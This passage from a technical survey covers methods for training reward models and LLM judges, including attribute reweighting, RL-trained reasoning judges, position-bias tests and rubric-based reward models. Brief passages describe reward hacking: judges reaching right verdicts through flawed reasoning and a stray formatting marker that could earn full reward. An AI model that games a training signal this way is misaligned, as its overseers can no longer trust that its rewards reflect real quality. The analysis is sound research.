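The methods differ greatly in how strongly they push apart the scores of the two responses in a pair, and the developer has to choose the values that control this by hand. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training scaled up.

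In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the numbers from the data instead. Their method divides the range of possible score gaps into segments, one for each rating, with ties in the middle, and learns the boundaries between segments at the same time as the scores. They compared it with the three hand-set methods, using three base models, two HelpSteer datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of their method beat all three alternatives in seven of the 12 comparisons. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench against 80.2% for the best alternative, but with Zephyr as the base model, it scored 76.8% against 80.7%.

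Learned boundaries also made the model less confident in its errors. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, in which it scored the wrong response 3.8 points higher on average. With learned boundaries, the model made 282 errors, and the average gap fell to 0.5. Errors with smaller gaps should do less damage when a policy trains on the scores. But Afsharrad and colleagues trained on the data eight times, which may have made the plain model unusually overconfident. They also penalized large boundary values, which probably shrinks all the gaps, including the correct ones. A developer can reasonably start by training only on which response was preferred, keep the strength ratings, and try learned boundaries if the model is confidently wrong.

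### Reweighting an existing judge

A scalar reward model has to learn from the labels both how to recognize qualities such as originality and how much each quality counts. Language models can already recognize many of these qualities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing judge unchanged and uses the labels only to learn how much each quality should count.

The judge compares two responses on 87 attributes, including clarity, factual accuracy, humour and storytelling quality. For each attribute, it decides which response has more of it, then decides again with the responses in the opposite order. The result, d, is +1 if both answers favour response A, −1 if both favour response B, and 0 otherwise. A logistic model then predicts the overall preference:

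P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

The labels determine only the weights, w, and the constant, b. Suppose the judge finds the shorter lighthouse story more concise and more original but less complete, and the weights on those attributes are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. If b is 0 and nothing else differs, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, as in the worked pair. For a magazine whose readers want every question answered, the weight on completeness might be 1.5. The probability falls to 0.40 and the longer story becomes the more likely choice, although the judge's description of the two stories hasn't changed.

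Cao and colleagues ran 21 judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, using 182.7 million calls. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and the 18 that were consistent about insight all found the first more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of hand-picked cases. They all agreed on how two answers about stand mixers differed in the attributes they were shown, but split evenly over which was better.

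The 85.9% figure applies only to fairly clear differences between responses. It leaves out two small judges with severe position bias and counts an attribute only if each of the two judges being compared gave the same answer in both orders, which was true of 22% of possible comparisons. With a single answer per attribute, agreement falls to 69.5%. Agreement is also lower on some of the attributes that matter most, such as factual accuracy, where all 21 judges averaged 64.2%.

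There is better evidence that judges weigh attributes differently. When two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Weights fitted to different halves of one judge's verdicts were very similar, but weights fitted to different judges' verdicts were much less similar.

### How much reweighting helps

Cao and colleagues matched a judge to a particular source by fitting new weights to three quarters of that source's labels, then tested the weights on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved on average.

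Part of the gain comes from one unusual source, the benchmark RM-Bench, where agreement rose by 29 points. In the pairs taken from it, the correct response was always plain and the wrong one elaborately formatted, so the weights could identify the winner from style alone. The average gain is 3.99 points without RM-Bench and 4.98 points on the 11 sources labelled with human or AI preferences.

Reweighting works less well when the better response is the one that is correct. On JudgeBench, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and agreement for the largest judge, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Kimi-K3 often picked the right answer when asked directly, but a weighted sum of attributes picked it less often.

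As the main comparison for the few-label case, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned four of the judges to give the right verdicts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows agreement with the labels on 11,765 held-out pairs. The full training data contained 35,156 pairs, with a median of 2,131 per source.

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | Reweighted, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
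|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Each fine-tuning result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The fine-tuned judges gave verdicts on pairs, so the experiment doesn't directly compare reweighting with a scalar reward model.

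Reweighting with human labels can also help a moderately sized open model score close to a much larger judge. On the same held-out pairs, Kimi-K3 scored 72.7% without any changes. Qwen3.5-27B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, came within a quarter of a point of that with 256 labels per source.

### What weighted attributes leave out

A linear model gives each attribute the same weight for every prompt in a source. Humour may improve a wedding toast and ruin a letter of condolence, but if both come from the same source, the model has to use one weight for both. It also can't let the effect of one attribute depend on another. A reader might enjoy an unresolved ending in a vivid story but find it irritating in a dull one. Cao and colleagues suggest that such cases may explain why fine-tuning did better with more data, though they didn't test this.

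The attribute comparisons also don't record the size of a difference, so a story that is slightly more original counts the same as one that is far more original. Cao and colleagues asked the judges how large each difference was but didn't use the answers. Some qualities are missing from the list of 87 attributes. The judge can compare how vivid or complete the lighthouse stories are, but no attribute covers whether leaving the letter unread is a satisfying choice. "Storytelling quality" might capture some of this, if the judge is good at evaluating stories.

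Like a scalar reward model, a single set of weights averages over people with opposing tastes. But it needs so few labels that a developer could fit separate weights for each group, or even for one editor willing to judge a few hundred pairs. The developer can also read the weights and notice, for example, that the judge rewards length.

### Choosing between a scalar model and reweighting

The choice depends first on how many labels the developer has for the particular taste they want to match:

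- **Fewer than about 100:** keep the prompted judge. With 32 labels per source, reweighting made two of the four judges slightly worse.
- **Between about 100 and 2,000:** reweight an existing judge. With 128 labels per source, all four judges improved, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points.
- **Several thousand or more:** train a scalar reward model, and compare it with a reweighted judge on held-out prompts before adopting it.

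The upper boundary is a rough guess based on the fine-tuning results. A scalar reward model starts with an untrained output layer, so it may need more labels than a fine-tuned judge to overtake reweighting. If correctness decides most pairs, the developer should check whether reweighting beats the unchanged judge.

Comparing one pair on all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 4,872 calls, while a scalar reward model needs eight passes. Using only the six most heavily weighted attributes reduces the 4,872 calls to 336. This lowered the four judges' agreement by 0.6 to 1.4 points, though Cao and colleagues used the full training data to pick the six.

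Reweighting is therefore better suited to comparing finished policies or labelling data than to scoring every response during training. A developer with a few hundred labels who needs a reward for GRPO could use a reweighted judge to label thousands of new pairs, then train a scalar reward model on them. Cao and colleagues didn't test this combination. The scalar model would learn the judge's mistakes about attributes, so the developer should set aside some human labels to test it. If the judge is a frontier model, the developer would also depend on frontier labels again.

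## Training a judge that reasons before its verdict

A generative judge gives its verdict as text, so it can reason first, for example by working out a sum or checking a date. A scalar reward model can't do this before it returns a number. Given the two lighthouse stories, a generative judge might list what matters in a short story, compare them on each point and finish with "A" or "B". Any language model will do this if prompted. Training one to do it better is harder, because a preference pair records which story won but usually contains no reasoning to imitate.

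The common solution is to grade only the judge's verdict and put no constraints on its reasoning. This doesn't require a teacher (a stronger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to copy). Many developers still use a teacher to start training, but how much it helps varies a lot.

### Turning a preference label into a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. A preference label lets developers treat judging the same way:

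1. The judge reads a prompt and two responses.
2. It writes its reasoning, then a verdict in a fixed format.
3. A program extracts the verdict and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

The program can check the judge's verdict only against the choice an annotator recorded. If a careless annotator chose the worse story, the program will reward the judge for choosing it too.

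Suppose the judge makes eight attempts at one pair and six match the label. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Other splits give different values:

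| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A pair provides no training signal when all eight attempts reach the same verdict, right or wrong, just as stories that all get the same score provide none. More pairs drop out as the judge improves, but generating their attempts still takes compute. Sampling a few verdicts per pair beforehand and keeping only the pairs with mixed results avoids some of this waste.

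The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage, which makes wrong labels more harmful. If seven of eight attempts pick the better response but the label is wrong, the one attempt that picked the worse response gets an advantage of +2.65.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while *RM-R1* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) uses 1 and −1. The choice shouldn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages in both cases. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, their judge's score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another. If they used the standard formula, these changes are mostly noise. The benchmarks have only 205 and 350 pairs, so gaps of a few points between judges on tests this small mean little.

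### Learning from written judgments

SFT is the simplest way to teach a judge to reason. A teacher model writes several judgments of each pair, the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label, and the judge learns to reproduce them. The judge can also be trained on its own judgments, selected the same way, but this may not improve it much. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, using the open model Qwen2-7B and pairs from creative tasks such as writing poems and headlines. Accuracy rose only from 53.6% to 54.6%.

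They suggest that SFT teaches the wording that correct judgments share. A model can learn to write "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" without learning when that is true and when the numbers should be swapped.

Ye and colleagues' own method, Con-J, uses DPO to train a model on right and wrong judgments of the same pair. The model judges each pair eight times, and a judgment counts as right if its verdict matches the preference label. Sometimes all eight verdicts are the same, so they also tell the model which answer is supposedly better and ask for a judgment to match, once with the true label and once with the false one. This guarantees at least one right judgment and one wrong one. Con-J reached 72.4% accuracy on the creative pairs, compared with 61.3% without the hinted judgments and 55.6% for a prompted GPT-4o.

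The small model generated all of Con-J's reasoning and people provided its labels, though ChatGPT wrote some of the responses. The public version is less independent of GPT models because Ye and colleagues trained it on the Skywork-Preference pairs, most of which indirectly reflect GPT judgments.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, applied DPO on a larger scale to train SFR-Judge. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 20 judgments for each item, and the labels, some from people and some from models, separated right from wrong. The 680,000 resulting pairs came in three kinds:

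- **Full judgments (70%):** a critique with the right verdict against a critique with the wrong one.
- **Verdicts alone (15%):** the same pairs without the critiques, because only a few words in a long judgment determine the verdict.
- **Reconstructed responses (15%):** the judge reads an evaluation and tries to write the responses it describes. The originals count as better than a small model's attempt.

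The 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge averaged 84.3% on seven pairwise benchmarks and the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 80.9%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o. The larger judge was trained from a model of the same size and family as its teacher, so it learned little from anything stronger than itself. The smaller judge learned from a stronger model, but one whose weights can be downloaded.

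Salesforce's FARE (2025) suggests that SFT can work better than Con-J's experiment implies, given enough data. Its training set has about 2.5 million examples across five kinds of evaluation task, including comparing responses and checking the steps of a solution. Each round of training consists of sampling judgments, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning the model on them. The 20-billion-parameter version outperformed specialized open judges with more than 70 billion parameters. FARE concentrates on reasoning tasks, which have many reliable labels, so it is weaker evidence about judging stories.

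### Reinforcement learning from labels

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with GRPO on 22,000 pairs, without teacher rationales. The pairs are synthetic, and no person or judge chose the winners. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot users, a language model wrote the rejected response by altering the prompt and answering the altered version. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected response was a solution with the wrong final answer.

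Training on labels made this way appears to improve a judge's accuracy on correctness more than on human preference. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% on pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, up from 65.7% before training. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The smaller J1 gained about four points on both. Whitehouse and colleagues say J1 beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on prompts without a checkable answer, but R1 scored higher on the Arena votes, with 68.0%.

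RM-R1 first trains its judge with SFT on judgments written by other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 pairs, and OpenAI's o3, which was shown the right answers, rewrote the roughly one quarter that Claude got wrong. RM-R1 then trains the judge with GRPO on about 64,000 more pairs. The judge starts by classifying the task. If the task involves reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. Otherwise, it writes a weighted rubric. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o and 78.8% for the best scalar model tested.

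In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) needed much less teacher data. They chose 707 varied pairs that a judge had got wrong at least once in three tries, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for them. They then trained on about 9,800 pairs in all, mostly human-labelled ones from HelpSteer2.

| Judge | Starting models | Training data | RewardBench | Remaining frontier input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
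| Con-J, public version | Qwen2 7B | 80,000 Skywork pairs | 87.1% | GPT verdicts behind many labels |
| SFR-Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 680,000 pairs of judgments | 88.7%, 92.7% | Some of the labels |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 85.7%, 93.3% | None in the labels or reasoning, but a language model wrote the responses |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | About 72,000 pairs | 85.2%, 91.4% | 8,700 rationales from Claude and o3, and GPT verdicts behind many labels |
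| Think-J | Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | About 9,800 pairs | 85.3%, 90.5% | 707 rationales from DeepSeek-R1 |

The starting models differ, so the table can't rank the methods. It does show that good scores on this benchmark don't require teacher rationales.

### How much the teacher adds

On RewardBench, Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% before training, 90.8% after reinforcement learning with their full instructions, and 91.4% when it had also been trained on rationales from Claude and o3. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it provided 5.0 points of the 5.6-point gain. The rationales may have done more to stabilize training. In a 14-billion-parameter model, rewards rose smoothly with the rationales but dropped sharply near the end of training without them.

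The teacher mattered more for Think-J's smaller model. Llama 3 8B went from 68.8% to 80.8% with GRPO alone, and to 84.1% when it learned from the 707 rationales before GRPO. A small model may need examples of good reasoning because it rarely produces any to reinforce, though two experiments with different models and data can't establish this.

A developer who wants to avoid frontier models could reasonably start with labels alone and, if training stalls, add a few hundred rationales written by an open model. The developer should also train a scalar model on the same pairs, because a reasoning judge doesn't always beat a scalar model by much. Con-J beat its scalar counterpart by three points on creative tasks but by less than a point on mathematics and code. With Think-J's HelpSteer2 data, the reasoning judge led the scalar model by eight points when both started from Qwen2.5 7B, but by 0.2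 with Llama 3 8B.

### Testing both orders

A pairwise judge can reason at length and still favour whichever response comes first. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the untrained Llama 3.1 8B picked the right response 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on only 32.3% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

The remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count a verdict only if it is the same both times. Conflicting verdicts amount to a tie. Testing in a single order can hide a lot of inconsistency. The larger J1 scored 72.9% on the verifiable pairs in one order, but 61.2% when it had to be right in both.

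Training can also use both orders. The table shows how the smaller J1 did on the verifiable pairs.

| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Simply adding the second order made almost no difference here, though it helped more on JudgeBench. Making the reward depend on both verdicts helped on both tests. The judge still changed its verdict on more than a quarter of pairs, so training doesn't remove the need to swap the order at test time.

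Published scores don't always follow this rule. For most of SFR-Judge's pairwise benchmarks, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran both orders and reported the better result. The untrained Llama model would score 67.4% on JudgeBench by that method, instead of 32.3%. They used the method for every judge, but it raises scores most for those with the most position bias.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, and the verdict-matching reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Guesses are less likely to be right in mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' solutions to mathematics problems and to compare their critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques. Models almost never reached a right answer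 through invalid mathematics, but they often gave a right verdict with a flawed critique.

A vague remark like "needs improvement" could match almost anything in another critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which also tries to align a judge's reasoning and not just its verdict, prompts a model to discard such remarks and keep specific problems backed by evidence.

A judge can also reach the right verdict by exploiting a flaw in the data. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork pairs, the rejected response contained a stray formatting marker that the chosen one lacked. They removed these pairs because a judge could have earned full reward on them by looking for the marker.

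Con-J's rationales improved with training, but they also matched its verdicts less often. For one maths word problem, the rationale described the first answer as "straightforward and accurate" and the second as also correct. The first was wrong, and Con-J correctly chose the second, but the rationale gave no reason for preferring it. When a rationale didn't clearly support the verdict, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. A developer could therefore use such mismatches to decide which pairs a person should review.

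### Learning from annotators' reasons

Some datasets, including HelpSteer3, record why annotators chose a response, but a reward based only on the verdict doesn't use their notes. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these notes to train a judge without a stronger teacher.

The student model reads the prompt and the two responses, then writes a judgment. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, reads the same material plus the annotator's note. At each position in the student's judgment, both models assign probabilities to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student never sees the note, so the finished judge doesn't need one.

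This gives the judge feedback on individual words, including the few that name its criteria. In a sample of judgments, those words made up 0.4% of the text but 11.1% of the training loss. In one case, the annotator had complained that a response was "difficult to read". The student spread its probability over several possible next criteria, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on readability. In another, the student gave an 83% probability to assessing a story's originality. The annotator cared about verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

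Hong and colleagues found that the second kind of correction was more useful. They measure the difference with an entropy shift:

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

Entropy, H, is high when probability is spread over many words and low when one word dominates. The shift is positive if the note made the teacher more certain and negative if it made the teacher less certain. The method trains only on the 30% of positions with the lowest shifts. Hong and colleagues suspect that training on positions with positive shifts makes the judge memorize particular phrases, while training on those with negative shifts teaches it that several criteria could apply. Training on the highest-shift positions instead gave worse results, which supports the choice of positions but not necessarily the explanation.

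They compared the method with verdict-only training under Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. The scores below are for judges built on Qwen3 30B.

| Training | RM-Bench chat | RewardBench 2 factuality | RewardBench 2 mathematics | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Notes, all positions | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
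| Notes, selected positions | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

The notes helped most where the judge had to decide what mattered, while verdict-only training did better on mathematics. The overall gain is less certain, because ignoring 30% or 50% of positions gave averages of 80.6% and 80.7%, barely above verdict-only training, and 70% was the best setting on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain.

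The annotators' notes also worked better than longer feedback from a frontier model. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a detailed rubric for each pair, a four-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.7%, compared with 79.0% with the notes. A developer collecting new labels should therefore ask annotators for a sentence naming the reason that decided their choice. A note such as "this one is better overall" gives the teacher no useful information.

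Anyone using HelpSteer3 this way should remove duplicates first. After discarding ties and multilingual pairs, Hong and colleagues found that about 35% of the rows were exact copies. Of roughly 1,553 distinct validation pairs, 918 also appeared in the training set.

### Scoring one response at a time

Pair labels can also train a judge to score single responses. J1's pointwise version reads each response separately, reasons about it and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Both scoring attempts earn a reward if the preferred response gets the higher score.

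*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) rewards each of the judge's attempts separately, by comparing its score with the other response's average. Suppose the judge scores the preferred story four times, giving 7, 8, 5 and 8, for an average of 7, and the other story four times, giving 6, 5, 7 and 6, for an average of 6. A score for the preferred story succeeds if it is above 6, so the 5 fails. A score for the other story succeeds if it is below 7, so the 7 fails. The reward can also grow with the margin. No one has to define what makes a story worth a 7, but as with a scalar model, the labels make scores comparable only within a prompt.

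Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM and a scalar model on the same pairs, both starting from Qwen3 8B. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench, 86.3% to 84.3%, and PaTaRM scored higher on RM-Bench, 78.7% to 70.3%. They also had each model pick the best of eight responses. With responses from a small model, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons against GPT-4.1-nano, and the scalar model's won 14.7%, about the same as random picks. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, the two were almost equal. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, so this test still depended on a frontier model.

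Pointwise judges have no position bias, but they produce ties. The smaller pointwise J1 ranked 53.8% of the verifiable pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. The best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9% and changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 28.7%. If a coin toss settles every tie and changed verdict, both score about 58%. Scored the same way, the 70-billion-parameter versions both reach about 72%. The pointwise judge reaches a decision more often, which is useful in GRPO, but it doesn't seem better at telling good responses from bad ones.

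### Making pairs for a small judge

Sometimes a developer has labels for single responses, such as whether each contains a hallucination. Two responses to different questions differ in many ways, so a small judge may not learn which difference determined the label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) addresses this by making a pair from each labelled response.

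DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same question that differs from the first as little as possible, except in whether it meets the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two in both orders, and the pair stays in the data only if both verdicts are correct. The judge is then trained on both the original labels and the new pairs, using SFT with written reasoning. In use, it scores only single responses.

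Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3 8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria. They report macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and gives both labels equal weight. The average was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on single responses and 90.4 with the pairs added. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three prompted frontier models, scored 78.6.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the labels, and the pairs added 2.5 points. The frontier models had to apply each criterion without examples, so some of their errors probably reflect unfamiliar labelling conventions. For instance, GPT 5.6 scored only 35.9 at recognizing AI-written text but beat the trained judge at checking whether a software tool had received the right inputs. The finished judge runs without a frontier model, but the two DeepSeek models wrote and checked its training pairs,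 and R1 supplied reasoning where the small model couldn't reach the right verdict.

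## Learning written criteria from preference pairs

A judge that reasons before its verdict has to work out what matters in a response and decide which response does better. With a rubric, one model can write a list of criteria for the prompt, and another can check responses against it. For the lighthouse prompt, the list might require that a letter arrives and ask for vivid language and a consistent tone. A developer can read and edit this list, whereas a scalar model outputs only a number. The list can also change with the prompt, unlike the fixed 87 attributes of the reweighted judges described earlier.

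However, every prompt needs its own rubric, and hiring experts to write thousands of them is too expensive. Developers therefore usually prompt a frontier model to write the rubrics, and often to apply them too.

Rubrics written from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write such rubrics and then apply them. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one on JudgeBench, and from 67.1% to 55.2% on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Ties may explain much of the loss, because generic criteria that both responses meet don't show which is better.

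Preference pairs contain no criteria, but they can be used to test a rubric. A rubric passes if a judge that follows it picks the response that won. Liu, Xu and colleagues used this test to filter the rubrics in OpenRubrics, then trained a rubric writer and a judge, together called Rubric-RM, to imitate the ones that passed. Later systems use the test as a reward, so the writer can learn to write better rubrics than the examples it started from.

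### Training the writer and the judge in turn

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a rubric writer and a pairwise judge, both built on Qwen-3-8B. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with SFT on synthetic rubrics and judgments, following the OpenRubrics recipe. GRPO then trains the two models in turn:

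1. The writer stays fixed and writes one rubric for each prompt.
2. The judge makes seven judgments of each pair using that rubric. A judgment earns a reward for matching the preference label and another for going through every criterion before the verdict.
3. The judge stays fixed while the writer produces six rubrics for each prompt. The judge makes one judgment with each, and the rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
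4. The cycle repeats on a new part of the data, for three rounds in all.

The judge goes first because the writer's reward depends on it. If the judge guesses whatever the rubric contains, good and bad rubrics earn the same reward on average. Xu and colleagues express this as the variance of the writer's update:

variance = E[p(1 − p)‖u‖²] + Var(p·u)

Here p is the probability that the judge is right with a given rubric, and u is the gradient that would make the writer more likely to produce that rubric. The first term is noise from the judge's verdicts, which is greatest when p is 0.5. The second term comes from differences between rubrics, and it disappears while the judge trains because the rubric is fixed. The proof that the writer's updates are noisier also assumes that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's.

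Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on ten sets of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. A majority vote of five judgments raised Rubric-ARM's average to 76.2%. Half of the ten sets test whether a response follows explicit instructions. On WritingPreferenceBench, a test of writing preferences outside its training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, ahead of Claude 4 Opus at 61.0%.

Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%, and dropping the reward for going through every criterion lowered it to 72.6%. In both cases, about three quarters of the loss came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25%. Using five votes recovered much of that loss, so the evidence for training the judge first is weaker than it looks from the averages.

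A rubric can help a judge choose the response that addresses the question. In one example, a prompt describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. JudgeLRM, which judges without a rubric, preferred a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars, and its judge chose the response that did.

Xu and colleagues also found a way to use a pairwise judge in GRPO with fewer judgments. They compare each sampled response only with one reference response from the policy, in both orders, and award half a point for each win. Eight responses then need 16 judgments, while comparing every pair in both orders would need 56.

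### Checking one response at a time

Rubric-ARROW, released by Jiang and colleagues in May 2026, also trains a writer and a judge in turn, but its judge evaluates one response at a time. A pairwise verdict merges all the criteria into one choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that checking each criterion separately records which ones a response met and gives a score that can be used directly as a reward.

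The writer sees only the prompt. It labels each criterion as a hard rule, which the prompt states explicitly, or a principle, such as clarity. The judge then reads the prompt, one response and the rubric, and writes an explanation and "true" or "false" for every criterion. The simplest score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

score = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each a is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The weight w is 3 for a hard rule and 1 for a principle.

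This score produces many ties, because a short list allows few different totals. Rubric-ARROW breaks them with the judge's probabilities. When the judge is about to write its verdict on a criterion, it assigns a probability to "true" and another to "false". The difference between them, called the margin, replaces the 1 or 0 in the formula. Suppose two lighthouse stories each satisfy the same two of three principles:

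| Criterion | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid language | True, margin 0.9 | True, margin 0.5 |
| Consistent tone | True, margin 0.6 | True, margin 0.3 |
| Original ending | False, margin −0.2 | False, margin −0.8 |
| Share of criteria met | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average margin | 0.43 | 0 |

The margins favour the first story. They measure the judge's confidence that each story passes, which doesn't necessarily reflect how vivid or original the story is.

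Jiang and colleagues tested whether this confidence is informative by comparing the margins with random probabilities. The random version did far worse, but it was a weak baseline because it also randomized pairs that had not been tied. Breaking only the ties at random is a fairer comparison, and it can be calculated from their published counts.

| Scoring rule | InfoBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
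| True or false, ties count as misses | 63.9% | 57.4% |
| True or false, coin toss for ties | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Probability margins | 83.6% | 70.9% |
| Random probabilities | 48.2% | 52.9% |

The margins beat a coin toss by about five points on InfoBench but barely beat it on IFBench, where they broke only 59% of ties correctly and overturned more right verdicts than wrong ones.

The weaker result matters for GRPO. A group of responses with tied scores has no effect on the policy, but scores based on margins will almost never tie exactly. The standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if eight stories are nearly equal, small differences in the judge's confidence can become large advantages. A developer could check a sample of such groups by hand before trusting the scores.

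### Rewarding the judge

Rubric-ARROW rewards its judge in the same way as PaTaRM in the previous section. The judge scores each response several times, and each attempt is rewarded if its score is on the correct side of the other response's average, meaning above it for the preferred response and below it for the rejected one. GRPO treats the attempts on both responses as one group. The writer stays fixed during this phase.

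Comparing each attempt with an average is more reliable than comparing it with a single attempt. If the scores have normally distributed noise, with the same standard deviation σ for both responses, and their long-run averages differ by Δ, the chance that an attempt lands on the correct side is:

P(correct) = Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

Here n is the number of attempts averaged, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With a true gap of one standard deviation, the chance is 0.76 for one attempt, 0.81 for four, and 0.83 for eight. It stays below about 0.84 however many attempts are averaged, because averaging removes the noise on only one side of the comparison.

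The theorem covers random errors but not consistent ones. If the judge usually scores the worse story higher, Δ is negative, and averaging makes the correct order less likely. The judge then earns low rewards, which is useful feedback if the label is right.

### Rewarding the rubric writer

In the other phase, the judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics for a prompt, and the judge scores both responses with each one. A rubric earns +1 if the preferred response scores higher and −1 otherwise. The shortest successful rubric earns +1.1 instead of +1 if the successful rubrics average at least five criteria. This condition removes the incentive to shorten rubrics that are already brief.

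Suppose four of the six rubrics succeed and have 4, 6, 7 and 7 criteria. The average is six, so the rubric with four criteria earns 1.1, the other three earn 1, and the two that fail earn −1. This rule gives a bonus for brevity and has no separate check for redundancy, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a penalty on long or redundant rubrics.

The bonus is small but can have a large effect. If all six rubrics succeed and one is shortest, that one gets a reward of 1.1 and the others get 1. The standard GRPO formula turns these rewards into advantages of +2.24 for the shortest rubric and −0.45 for each of the others, so on easy pairs the writer learns only to be brief. Removing the length rule lowered Rubric-ARROW's average from 73.1% to 72.3%, so the rule seems to help slightly, though three of the ten tests improved without it.

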